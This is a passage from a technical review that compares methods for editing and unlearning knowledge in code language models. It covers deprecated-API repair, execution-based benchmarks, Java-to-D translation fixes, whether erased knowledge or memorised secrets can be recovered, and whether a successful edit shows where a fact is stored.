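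REPLACEAPI needs no preparation, but it takes longer than an edited model when it has to make a repair. On EDAPIBench, a completion from Qwen2.5-Coder took 3.31 seconds with REPLACEAPI and 1.56 seconds after an AdaLoRA-L edit. Most of the difference presumably comes from running the model a second time, which few completions need in ordinary use. In Wang's data, the models wrote a deprecated call in roughly 3% to 8% of completions, even at points where a programmer had used one of the APIs being tested. At those rates, the second run would add no more than about 0.14 seconds per completion on average. However, every completion has to wait for the scan, so the programmer can't watch the line appear token by token.

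Lin and colleagues recommend REPLACEAPI for closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, but Wang and colleagues say it can't work there because users don't control how the model generates its text. Whether it works presumably depends on whether the service lets users supply the beginning of the model's answer. For such models, Wang and colleagues instead suggest inserting a comment that tells the model which API to use. With GPT-3.5, this produced the new API in 97.2% of cases, but only 20.5% of the lines matched the reference, even though the comparison ignored the names of returned variables.

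On this evidence, REPLACEAPI is the better choice for a simple name change. It works on more code, does less harm and needs only a list of old and new names, and a team can switch the list off for projects on an older version of the library. Editing suits an open model that has to respond without delay, especially if programmers keep writing code like the examples used for the edit. When the arguments or return values also change, as with torch.svd(), neither method reliably produces the right line in unfamiliar code.

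## Do edits hold when the generated code is run?

A program can fail even when one of its lines contains the right API, so Chhetri and colleagues ran the programs that edited models wrote. They released the first version of their study in November 2025 and a larger revision in 2026. The revision covers 2,040 problem instances, seven editing methods and three models of about 7 billion parameters each.

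### Invented changes in a sandbox

Real API changes are awkward for this kind of test, because one model may have seen the new function in training while another has not. The group instead invented 140 changes to Python functions, of five kinds:

- The function gets a new name, so `tuple()` becomes `create_tuple()`.
- It needs an extra argument, so `bin(n)` becomes `bin(n, prefix_required=True)`.
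- Its arguments swap places, so `shutil.move(src, dst)` becomes `shutil.move(dst, src)`.
- It returns a tuple, so a program has to write `math.sqrt(n)[0]` to get the number.
- It accepts an optional extra argument, as `torch.cuda.device_count()` does, and the old call still works.

Each program ran in a sandbox, an isolated copy of Python with the change already applied. A call written the old way fails there or does the wrong thing, unless the change only adds an optional argument.

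After each single edit, the model attempted new problems that call for the changed function and unrelated problems that don't. The table gives Pass@5 (success within five attempts). Before editing, all three models scored 1.00 on both sets.

| Method | New uses, CodeLlama | New uses, CodeQwen | New uses, DeepSeek | Unrelated, CodeLlama | Unrelated, CodeQwen | Unrelated, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
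| FT-L | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GRACE | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MALMEN | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| MEMIT | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| PMET | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| ROME | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

FT-L and the two memory methods did far less harm to unrelated tasks than the others. MEMIT, PMET and ROME broke most unrelated programs in CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder but did much less damage in CodeQwen. Li's group had found that ROME edits rarely worked in CodeQwen, so these edits may have had less effect of any kind there.

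The methods failed in different ways on one task, which was to decide whether the binary form of a number has an even count of 1s. The edit concerned a new required argument of `bin()`. After FT-L, GRACE, A-GRACE and MALMEN edits, CodeLlama wrote a sensible program that failed because it still called `bin(n)` without the new argument. After the MEMIT edit, the program lacked the word `def` and had a stray bracket. After the ROME edit, the model wrote only the function's first line. After the PMET edit, it kept repeating the fragment `f[n] if n else` without closing the bracket it had opened.

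### What would an unedited model score?

The starting scores of 1.00 come from programs that ran under the old API. Chhetri and colleagues don't report running an unedited model in the changed sandbox, so the drop to 0.64 is hard to interpret. An unedited model would also lose points there because it would keep writing the old calls. The table therefore mixes failure to learn the change with damage from the edit.

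GRACE's scores on new uses may be close to what an unedited model would get, so they provide a rough substitute for the missing run. GRACE changes the model's output only near a stored example, and in the reference-based tests its edits almost never carried over to reworded inputs, let alone different programs. On unrelated tasks, it left CodeLlama's Pass@1 almost unchanged, at 0.70 compared with 0.71 before. FT-L and A-GRACE work quite differently but scored within 0.03 of GRACE on new uses in every model, which also suggests that all three methods left the model's output on new uses mostly unchanged.

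With GRACE as the stand-in, we can measure how much the other methods raise or lower Pass@1. In CodeLlama, GRACE scored 0.48 on new uses and ROME scored 0.24, or 50% of GRACE's score. On unrelated tasks, GRACE scored 0.70 and ROME scored 0.34, or 49%. The next table gives these percentages for the four methods that did the most damage.

| Method | CodeLlama, new uses | CodeLlama, unrelated | CodeQwen, new uses | CodeQwen, unrelated | DeepSeek, new uses | DeepSeek, unrelated |
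|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50% | 49% | 80% | 78% | 35% | 40% |
| MEMIT | 35% | 39% | 85% | 84% | 33% | 37% |
| PMET | 46% | 50% | 94% | 97% | 37% | 40% |
| MALMEN | 58% | 70% | 70% | 69% | 94% | 75% |

If an edit taught a model the new API, the model should do relatively better on new uses than on unrelated tasks. Only DeepSeek-Coder edited with MALMEN clearly does. In most other cases the two percentages are within a few points of each other, as they would be if the edit had generally damaged the model and taught it nothing that carried over to new uses. This estimate depends on GRACE being close to no edit, and running the unedited models directly would give much better evidence.

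The first version of the study, which had 797 problems and whose changes all renamed functions, also tested the problems used for the edits. With GRACE's two larger settings, CodeLlama solved about 65% of the edited problems within five attempts, compared with 41% before the edit under the old names. This is the clearest success in either version. In CodeQwen, GRACE scored 27% on the edited problems and 28% on new ones, and three different settings gave identical results, so the edits probably had no effect. In DeepSeek-Coder, GRACE scored under 4% on the edited problems but about 19% on new uses of the same functions, so the stored correction seems to have broken programs in the cases it was meant to fix.

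### Programs that use the new call, and programs that avoid it

Chhetri and colleagues then separated adoption from workarounds on a narrower set of problems, apparently those whose reference solutions use the function. After a GRACE edit, CodeLlama's Pass@5 was 0.41, of which 0.13 came from adoption and 0.28 from workarounds. Across all methods and models, adoption ranged from 0.09 to 0.19.

The paper's table contains exceptions to its claim that workarounds were more common than adoption for every method and model. MEMIT in CodeLlama scored 0.10 for adoption and 0.06 for workarounds, and adoption was also more common for MEMIT, PMET and ROME in DeepSeek-Coder. These edits damaged the models badly, which may have made workarounds harder to produce, since they often take more code than a single call.

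Even the adoption scores may overstate what the models learned. When a change only adds an optional argument, a call written the old way still uses the target function and passes the tests. If the study counts such a program as adoption, an unedited model would earn some adoption too. If the problems are spread evenly over the five kinds of change, about one in five would allow this, which is close to the highest adoption score. Evidence from the first version, in which every old call failed, is consistent with this. With five attempts, CodeLlama adopted the new name correctly in 6.5% of cases, DeepSeek-Coder in 0.3% and CodeQwen in none. The two versions use different problems and slightly different counts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

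On the ten test problems that have no workaround, no method solved more than two (a score of 0.20) in any model. The starting scores on these problems were already below 1.00, at 0.40 for CodeLlama, 0.70 for CodeQwen and 0.80 for DeepSeek-Coder.

Solving these two problems may not reflect any learning either. After an A-GRACE edit, CodeLlama's rates for compiling and for passing were both exactly 0.20, whether it had one attempt or five. So it solved the same two problems every time, and its code for the other eight never compiled. One of the published examples asks for the number of available graphics processors minus ten, and the only change to its function is a new optional argument, so old calls still work. If the five edits behind these problems cover the five kinds of change, with two test problems each, a model that ignored every edit could solve only the two optional-argument problems.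 The published examples are consistent with this, since they show three functions, each with a different kind of change.

Some failures had little to do with the API. In the graphics-processor problem, CodeQwen wrote correct code after a MALMEN edit but named its function `count_gpus_minus_10` instead of `count_gpus_minus10`, so the tests could not find it. Another problem, from outside this set, was to raise a number to a large power, given as a list of digits, when `pow()` now returned a tuple. After a MALMEN edit, CodeQwen correctly added `[0]` to both of its `pow()` calls, but it failed because it computed the exponent from the list's length instead of its digits.

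### One edit after another

A maintainer who relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. When tested this way, most methods made the model unusable. The table gives Pass@5 after successive edits.

| Method | New uses, CodeLlama | New uses, CodeQwen | New uses, DeepSeek | Unrelated, CodeLlama | Unrelated, CodeQwen | Unrelated, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
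| GRACE | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| A-GRACE | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET and ROME (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models that scored zero failed in different ways. After MEMIT edits, no model produced a program that compiled. After MALMEN edits, CodeLlama still had a Compiles@5 of 0.61 on new uses, but every program failed its tests, while the other two models wrote nothing that compiled. After PMET edits, CodeQwen had a Compiles@5 of 1.00 and a Pass@5 of 0.00. A program can compile without doing anything useful, so the compile rate alone is a poor measure of whether a model still works.

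A-GRACE kept working in CodeQwen but failed in the other two models. In Li's tests, its looser matching already brought many unrelated requests within the radius. With many stored corrections, almost every prompt may fall near one of them and receive an output meant for a different program, which would explain why scores dropped to zero even on unrelated tasks.

GRACE was the only method that kept working in all three models. Its scores on unrelated tasks were almost the same as after a single edit, but its scores on new uses fell by about 0.11 or 0.12. Some of the added entries may have interfered with problems close to the edited ones. Or the sandbox may have enforced many changes at once, so that a program could fail because of a second outdated call. In that case, an unedited model would have lost points too. As with single edits, GRACE's stability mainly shows that it doesn't harm the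 model, and is weak evidence that the model has learned any of the changes.

The first version of the study tracked the decline over as many as 287 successive edits. More than half of the total loss came within the first 10 to 20. DeepSeek-Coder's success rate on the edited problems, for example, fell from 49% to below 10% within the first 20 edits. Libraries such as NumPy have deprecated far more than 20 functions from one major version to the next, so a maintainer updating a model would see this decline long before making all the necessary edits.

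### Correcting translations from Java to D

Xue and colleagues got better results on a different problem. On KECode, their benchmark for translating Java into D, the unedited CodeLlama translated 345 of 600 functions correctly. Another 14 compiled but failed a test, and 241 didn't compile.

Four kinds of error caused 141 of the failures to compile. The model wrote C-style array declarations (50 programs), used a string's length as an ordinary integer without converting it (47), wrote C-style conversions (26), or used names that don't exist in D (18). The group used each method to correct all four kinds of error together.

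The paper reports its results as percentages of different groups, which makes it hard to see how many programs changed. Converting the percentages back to counts gives whole numbers. "Targeted" programs are those with one of the four errors, and TCPE here is the version with 16,384 transcoder units.

| Method | Correct before | Targeted programs fixed | Other programs fixed | Programs broken | Correct after |
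|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPE | 350 | 46 | 12 | 24 | 384 |
| Examples in the prompt | 345 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 368 |
| LoRA | 345 | 41 | 12 | 36 | 362 |
| FiNE | 345 | 41 | 12 | 47 | 351 |
| A-GRACE | 345 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 346 |
| WISE | 345 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 345 |
| ROME | 345 | 42 | 13 | 56 | 344 |
| Fine-tuning | 345 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 338 |
| MEMIT | 345 | 10 | 5 | 77 | 283 |
| PMET | 345 | 18 | 10 | 133 | 240 |

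(WISE keeps edits in a separate memory and routes each input either to that memory or to the original weights.)

ROME repaired almost as many targeted programs as TCPE but broke more than twice as many. This supports the case for editing a sparse layer. Editing also lowered CodeLlama's HumanEval score, from 28.66% of problems solved to 21.91% with MEMIT and 15.24% with PMET.

The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 57.5% to 64.0%, where 57.5% is the score of the original CodeLlama, before the group replaced one of its layers with a transcoder. With the transcoder but no edit, the model scored 58.33%, so the edit itself added 5.67 percentage points. The replacement probably didn't make the model better at D. When the group tried transcoders of three sizes at three different layers, accuracy ranged from 56.12% to 58.33%, and the version used for the headline result happened to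 score highest.

TCPE's lead over simpler methods also depends on the threshold for how active a unit must be before the edit changes it. Across the eight thresholds tried, accuracy ranged from 61.50% to 64.00%, and the main table uses the best one. The scores all come from the same 600 functions, so some of the lead may be due to a lucky choice of threshold. When the edit changed every active unit, accuracy was 61.83%, barely above the 61.33% from putting examples in the prompt. A fair test would choose the threshold on one set of functions and report accuracy on another.

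The group also restricted LoRA to two attention matrices in a single layer, with a rank of 8. LoRA's 60.33% applies only to that set-up, and training more layers might have given a better or worse result.

Xue and colleagues started from translations that had failed the tests, found the wrong piece of D and corrected it by hand. They describe no separate set of functions for this step, so the benchmark probably includes the functions that supplied the corrections. But if each kind of error needed only one correction, at most four of TCPE's 46 repairs could be to those functions. The other repairs would still show that a correction carried over to different programs.

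Removing an error is easier than producing a correct program. In a separate experiment, the group corrected only the string-length error, which affected 52 programs generated by the model with the transcoder. At one threshold, the number of programs with this error fell to 7, but only 18 of the original 52 passed their tests. At least 27 failed for some other reason, perhaps because the compiler had stopped at the first error and not reported a second.

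ROME did much less damage here than in Chhetri's experiments, although both groups edited a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Several differences between the studies might explain this. Xue's group edited layer 19 and used code to estimate which neurons usually fire together. The first version of Chhetri's study used layer 5, following earlier work on other models. The corrections in KECode are also very short, such as adding `cast(int)` to an expression. Neither group tested these differences one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown.

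The edit may also be easier to make. A C-style array declaration is wrong in every D program, and the same correction applies wherever it appears. A changed API, by contrast, requires the model to recognise many different situations that call for the function. KECode is therefore better evidence that editing can correct a recurring syntax mistake than that it can keep a model up to date with a library.

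### Putting the documentation in the prompt

A programmer can also show the model the documentation. *CodeUpdateArena*, the 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, compares this with training. GPT-4 generated 161 fictional updates to 54 functions from seven Python packages, along with 670 programming problems in which the updates would be useful. Most of the updates add something to a function.

The group used LoRA to train the model on one update at a time, in two ways. The first used only the update's documentation. The second used solved problems, combining two examples of the target update, each repeated twice, with two examples of another update chosen at random. The group then tested the model trained the second way on problems left out of the training.

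The table gives UPass@5, which counts only successes that depend on the update, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | Documentation in the prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 71.9 | – | – |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 7.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 (6.7B) | 5.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 (7B) | 6.4 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 47.2 |

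Training on the documentation had no measurable effect. Putting the same text in the prompt helped every model, but helped the two large commercial models far more than the small open ones. For the small models, training on solved problems worked best by far. A model can apparently learn to reproduce a description of a function without learning to use it in a program.

After this training, pass@1 on a sample of HumanEval problems fell from 39.8% to 17.0% in CodeLlama and from 67.1% to 37.3% in DeepSeek-Coder v1.5. It rose slightly in DeepSeek-Coder v1, from 49.3% to 52.5%, which the paper leaves to future work to explain. The documentation averaged only 129 tokens, and putting it in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot harm the model's performance on other tasks.

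Part of the gain from training on solved problems came from learning what the benchmark's problems are like. When Liu's group trained DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 only on examples of updates other than the one being tested, its UPass@5 was 21.1%, about as high as with the right documentation in the prompt. The model may have learned to guess plausible new arguments, which is easier when one language model has invented them all. When training included examples of the target update, the score reached 50.3%, so those examples still made a large difference.

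Liu and colleagues also ran the unedited models with the updated functions in place, a comparison that Chhetri's study lacks. The unedited DeepSeek-Coder v1 solved 46.6% of the problems within five attempts, but its UPass@5 was only 5.2%, so most of its successes did not use the update. After training on solved problems, it solved 58.7%, and its UPass@5 was 44.0%. The training therefore increased use of the update much more than it increased the share of problems solved. In DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, the share of problems solved fell from 64.3% to 61.3%, while use of the updates rose sharply.

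These baselines can't replace the one missing from Chhetri's study, because the updates in *CodeUpdateArena* mostly leave old calls working. But they show how much an unedited model can achieve in a changed environment, so it would be misleading to credit all of an edited model's success to the edit.

The learning rate strongly affected the results. For both DeepSeek models, training beat documentation in the prompt only at rates above 0.0001, and Liu's group used 0.001 in the main experiment. In 2026, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* used the same benchmark with a rate of 0.00002 on Qwen-3-4b-Instruct, a newer but also small model. Rates suited to different models may not be comparable, but the result of a comparison between training and documentation can depend on the rate chosen.

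Invented updates keep the answers out of the training data but are somewhat less realistic. *CODESYNC* (2025) instead tracks real library updates from January 2023 onwards and collects real calls to the changed functions. It tests 14 open and commercial models and finds that they still struggle with changed APIs. Training methods improve the results, but problems remain.

On this evidence, a new API is better described in the prompt than trained into the model, provided the model is good at following documentation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the documentation, used the updates successfully far more often than any of the small models did after training. However, the experimenters supplied the right page every time, while a programming tool has to find it first. Even with full documentation, many programs in the tests by Ashik and colleagues failed to run.

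## Does removed or overwritten knowledge stay gone?

A model can stop suggesting torch.svd() while the knowledge behind the suggestion stays in its weights. In the toy layer from earlier, setting the key of neuron 1 to zero stops the layer from favouring "svd". But the neuron's value, (3, 0), remains, so restoring the key brings the old answer back. A programmer who only wants current code may never notice. The leftover knowledge matters more if someone later trains the model on a company's older code, or if the person editing the model was trying to remove a password.

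Researchers can test in several ways whether a model still holds knowledge that was removed or overwritten. They can ask for it in another form, for instance by having the model pick from four answers instead of writing its own. They can examine the model's internal vectors for signs of the old answer. They can also retrain the model briefly on related text that leaves out the answers, then check whether it gives them again. Retraining on the answers themselves would prove little, because a model that never knew them could learn them that way too.

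### The old fact behind an edit

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite a fact or only suppress it. They used three general language models, not code models. Each edit replaced a true statement with a false one, such as that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They used ROME to make one edit at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, and MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts at once.

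The group then trained a single mask for all the edits, with a 0 or a 1 for every weight in an edited matrix. A 0 deletes the weight and a 1 keeps its edited value, so the mask removes individual weights rather than whole neurons. Training favoured masks that made the model prefer the original answer, deleted at most about 10% of the weights, and kept the outputs close to those of the unedited model.

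The table shows results for edits not used to train the mask. "Original preferred" means the model gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Original preferred, after the edit | Original preferred, with the mask | Top prediction same as before the edit, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% | 77% |
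| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% | 60% |

The mask also reversed ROME edits to kinds of fact that were missing from its training, undoing 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. The mask can't have supplied the original answers, so those must have come from the model.

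These percentages are less impressive than they look because the measure compares only two answers. A model that had lost both the edit and the original fact would still prefer the original about half the time. The last column avoids this problem, but in GPT-2 XL the original answer had an average probability of only 4.5% before any editing, so the model's top prediction was probably often some other word. The results are strong evidence that one mask can undo many edits, but somewhat weaker evidence that the original facts survive intact.

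Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits act mainly through attention. They split the answer token's score into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the contribution of the edited feed-forward layer from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers also contributed far more. The contributions of later feed-forward layers changed little. On this account, the edit writes such a strong signal that later attention layers pick it up and the original fact no longer reaches the output. The mask removed most of the extra attention.

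Part of this pattern would appear with any successful ROME edit. ROME writes the new answer at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the position where the model makes its prediction. A larger contribution from attention therefore isn't enough to show that the edit works by distracting the model.

The group also kept the mask in place while making new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them, and the paper reports no comparison with a random mask of the same size.

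If ROME edits behave the same way in code models, an edit that makes a model call torch.linalg.svd() would leave much of the old association in place. This is plausible because ROME adds a change to only one layer. Undoing the edits required access to the weights, so the experiment gives no evidence that the old call would return in ordinary use.

### Erasing a concept from more than the feed-forward layers

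Some methods aim to erase a whole subject without replacing it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) studies the erasure of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are again general models. The paper argues that erasure often fails because it leaves the token embeddings unchanged. These vectors represent each token before the first block, and they already carry meaning. For example, the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" may share a component related to Harry Potter. If an edit changes only the feed-forward layers, that component still enters the model, and retraining can build on it to restore the concept.

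Their method, EMBER, breaks embeddings into shared components. It collects the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and approximates each token's embedding e as a weighted sum:

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + y₃z₃ + …

Each z is a direction that only about 1% of these tokens use. EMBER keeps the directions that weigh at least twice as heavily on the concept's own tokens as on neutral ones, and a language model checks that they fit the concept. It then subtracts them:

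e_new = e − δ · (sum of the y·z terms for the concept)

With δ = 1, EMBER removes exactly the part it found. Larger values overshoot, but often worked better. The edit affected at most 174 tokens in Llama, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

For the feed-forward layers, the group used a related method called SNMF, which finds small groups of neurons that fire together on the concept. It calculates one direction that these neurons read and another that they write, both of length 1, and removes them from the neurons' keys and values:

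k_new = k − δ(k·f_in) f_in

v_new = v − δ(v·f_out) f_out

In the toy layer, if f_out is (1, 0) and δ is 1, the value (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and the value (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Editing only the keys suppressed the concept more than editing only the values. Suslik and colleagues edited both anyway, because otherwise the values would stay in the weights.

To test recovery, they briefly retrained each erased model on paragraphs about the concept that did not directly answer the test questions. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. RMU and CRISP are earlier erasure methods that leave the embeddings unchanged.

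| Method | Concept, multiple choice | The same after retraining | Concept, open questions | Similar topics, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4 | – | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 4.2 | 44.9 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 8.1 | 56.4 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 43.4 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 10.8 | 56.0 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 6.7 | 56.1 |

RMU seemed to have removed the knowledge completely before retraining, with multiple-choice accuracy slightly below chance. Retraining brought accuracy back to 70%, so most of the knowledge was still there in some form. Results also depend on the format of the question. After CRISP, the model could answer under 5% of open questions, but it could still pick out the right answer 37% of the time.

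The combination of SNMF and EMBER held up best, regaining only about 6 points in each model. But it lowered accuracy on open questions about similar topics from 79.3% to 56.1%, and on a general knowledge test from 65.0% to 60.4%.

An edit that damages the embedding of "Hogwarts" may also slow relearning by making it harder for the model to learn from any text about Hogwarts. A low score after retraining would then reflect this damage as well as missing knowledge. Traces of the knowledge may also survive in the output matrix, which EMBER leaves unchanged because even small changes there ruined the model's text.

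### What this means for a masked API

The masks of Haider and colleagues set keys to zero and left both the values and the embeddings unchanged. By Suslik's argument, such a mask blocks access to knowledge of NumPy without erasing it. A zeroed key can also recover through ordinary training. One training step changes it in proportion to

f′(0) · (v·g) · x

where g is the direction in which training pushes the layer's output, and f′(0) is the slope of f at zero. For GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use, this slope is one half. If neuron 1 of the toy layer used GELU, renewed training on code with torch.svd() would move its zeroed key towards inputs like (2, 1), because its value still favours "svd". If the value were zero too, and the neuron had no learned constant, neither part would receive any push. Other neurons would have to relearn the association.

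A simple way to test whether the NumPy mask survives relearning would be to retrain the masked model on code that uses some NumPy functions, then check whether it also recovers others that were absent from that code.

Editing embeddings would be a risky way to remove a deprecated API call. After EMBER erased Harry Potter, Gemma could still talk about Prince Harry, because the token "Harry" has many other uses. The token "svd" has few uses outside the decomposition, and both the old PyTorch call and the new one contain it. Removing its meaning would harm the model's knowledge of both calls.

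### Removing memorised secrets and licensed code

Research on code models has concentrated instead on text that a model has memorised word for word. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2025) scanned about 5 million Python files and found possible secrets, such as passwords, keys and email addresses, in about 18% of them. For each of five code models, they collected 10,000 samples with secrets that the model could reproduce almost perfectly. They then tried to remove 32 at a time.

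The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse and makes the whole file less likely. The group's own method, CodeEraser, reverses training only on the secret:

loss = −L(secret) + 0.5 · L(surrounding code) + 0.1 · D

L is the usual prediction loss. D pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the secret and keeps them close to the original ones on unrelated code. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent.

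| Method | Tokens of the secret predicted correctly | HumanEval, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96.26 | 61.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.15 | 40.67 |
| Gradient ascent with D on whole files | 16.63 | 48.54 |
| CodeEraser | 8.49 | 61.65 |

CodeEraser removed the most and did not measurably reduce this model's coding ability. Coding ability fell more in some older models, with CodeParrot's Pass@1 dropping from 4.34% to 3.86%.

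Chu and colleagues, however, use a rather lenient test for forgetting. They count a secret as forgotten once the model predicts it no better than ordinary code it has never seen. Ordinary code is easier to predict than a random key because it is full of brackets and keywords. In the smallest CodeGen model, a secret counted as forgotten even though the model still predicted 45% of its tokens from the preceding ones. None of the study's four research questions concerns recovery, so its results don't show whether retraining would bring the secrets back.

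Prompting alone provides some evidence that traces of removed knowledge remain. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning cut direct leaks by up to 72% in three code models, but the remaining leaks became more indirect, coming through associations the models had learned.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested recovery by prompting the models, but not by retraining them. To simulate copyrighted code, they trained CodeLlama-7B on 100 files until it had memorised them, then tried to make it forget them. Existing methods removed about 90% of the text by the study's measure, but coding ability fell by more than 60%. Their alternative, PROD, sets the probability of each unwanted token to zero and shares that probability among the other likely tokens. If a model gives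 "svd" 60%, "linalg" 30% and "norm" 10%, the training target becomes 0%, 75% and 25%. When prompted with the opening of a forgotten file, models treated with PROD produced continuations with a similarity of about 0.05 to the original, compared with over 0.3 for the other methods.

### Why an API is not a string

A model that can no longer produce a password has little to rebuild it from, because the password has one exact form, its characters follow no pattern, and no other code depends on it. Knowledge of an API is easier to rebuild, because the API appears in thousands of different programs and related functions reveal much about it. For example, a model that had lost torch.svd() could still guess the function's name and purpose from numpy.linalg.svd().

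Stopping a model from suggesting a deprecated function may be better than removing its knowledge of the function, because someone who maintains an old project needs a model that can read torch.svd() and explain how to replace it. For a password, leaving the knowledge in the model would be a failure.

In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) applied eight unlearning methods to deprecated APIs in three code models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They kept prompts for which a model wrote the deprecated call at least once in five attempts, then used half for unlearning and half for testing. The best overall method, gradient difference, reverses training on lines with the deprecated call and trains normally on other lines the model had written for the same prompts. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's results on the test half, in percent.

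| Method | Lines with the old call | Lines with the new call | Unrelated API calls preserved | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.90 | 19.95 | – | 51.83 |
| Gradient difference | 5.06 | 35.76 | 95.24 | 51.22 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.95 | 4.04 | 53.44 | 42.68 |
| Training on random answers | 0.07 | 0.03 | 50.04 | 0.61 |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.66 | 86.20 | 42.99 | 4.26 |

Gradient difference removed most of the old calls with little other damage. Part of the rise in new calls came from the training itself, since the lines used could contain them. The random-answer row shows that even a ruined model scores about 50% for preserving unrelated calls, so the scores for gradient ascent and AdaLoRA-L are very poor. AdaLoRA-L hardly changed HumanEval scores in Lin's tests of individual edits. Here it apparently had to handle about 80 APIs together, and the damage resembles the collapse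 after successive edits.

Unlearning was less effective when a library had deprecated the function after the model's training data ended. In StarCoder2, the old call remained in 16.0% of lines for these functions, compared with 3.5% for the others. In DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. However, only three functions in the StarCoder2 comparison and seven in the DeepSeek-Coder comparison were deprecated that late. If the pattern holds for more functions, unlearning works least well on the newest deprecations, which a maintainer would most want to fix.

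The group also compared the models' internal vectors before and after unlearning. The changes were mostly in the upper layers, and those caused by gradient difference were fairly small. That would fit a model that still recognises situations calling for torch.svd() and avoids the call only near the output, but the comparison doesn't test whether the old call can still be read from the lower layers. The study also didn't test retraining, so it is unknown how quickly training on a few old PyTorch projects would bring the deprecated calls back.

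## Does a successful edit show where the knowledge was stored?

Researchers who use locate-then-edit methods change the weights where they think the model stores a fact. When the model then gives the new answer, they count this as evidence that the fact was stored there. If that inference were sound, a successful edit from torch.svd() to torch.linalg.svd() would also show where the model had stored the old call.

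At first, a successful edit seems to show where the knowledge was stored. The editor picks a tiny part of the model's billions of weights before making the edit. If that part had nothing to do with the fact, we would expect changing it to do nothing or cause random damage. Instead, the model gives exactly the answer the editor wanted.

The toy layer from earlier shows that an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the knowledge was stored. For the input (2, 1), neuron 1 supplies nearly all of the push towards "svd", while neuron 2 adds the same amount to "svd" and "linalg". If we leave neuron 1 alone and change the value of neuron 2 from (1, 1) to (−5, 7), the output becomes (6, 0) + (−5, 7) = (1, 7), the same as when we rewrote neuron 1. The edit works even though neuron 2 had no part in the old preference. So a successful edit shows that a change in one place is sufficient to change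 the answer. To conclude that the fact was stored there, we would also have to know that comparable edits elsewhere fail.

### Facts in one layer, edits in another

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, causal tracing (damaging the input and restoring saved states) gave every layer a score for how much of the fact it carried. The group then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured

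success = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.90.

If ROME worked by overwriting the stored fact, it should do best in the layers with the highest tracing scores. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Average edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer except the last. Meng's group had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts, which can match even when tracing scores don't predict edit success for individual facts.

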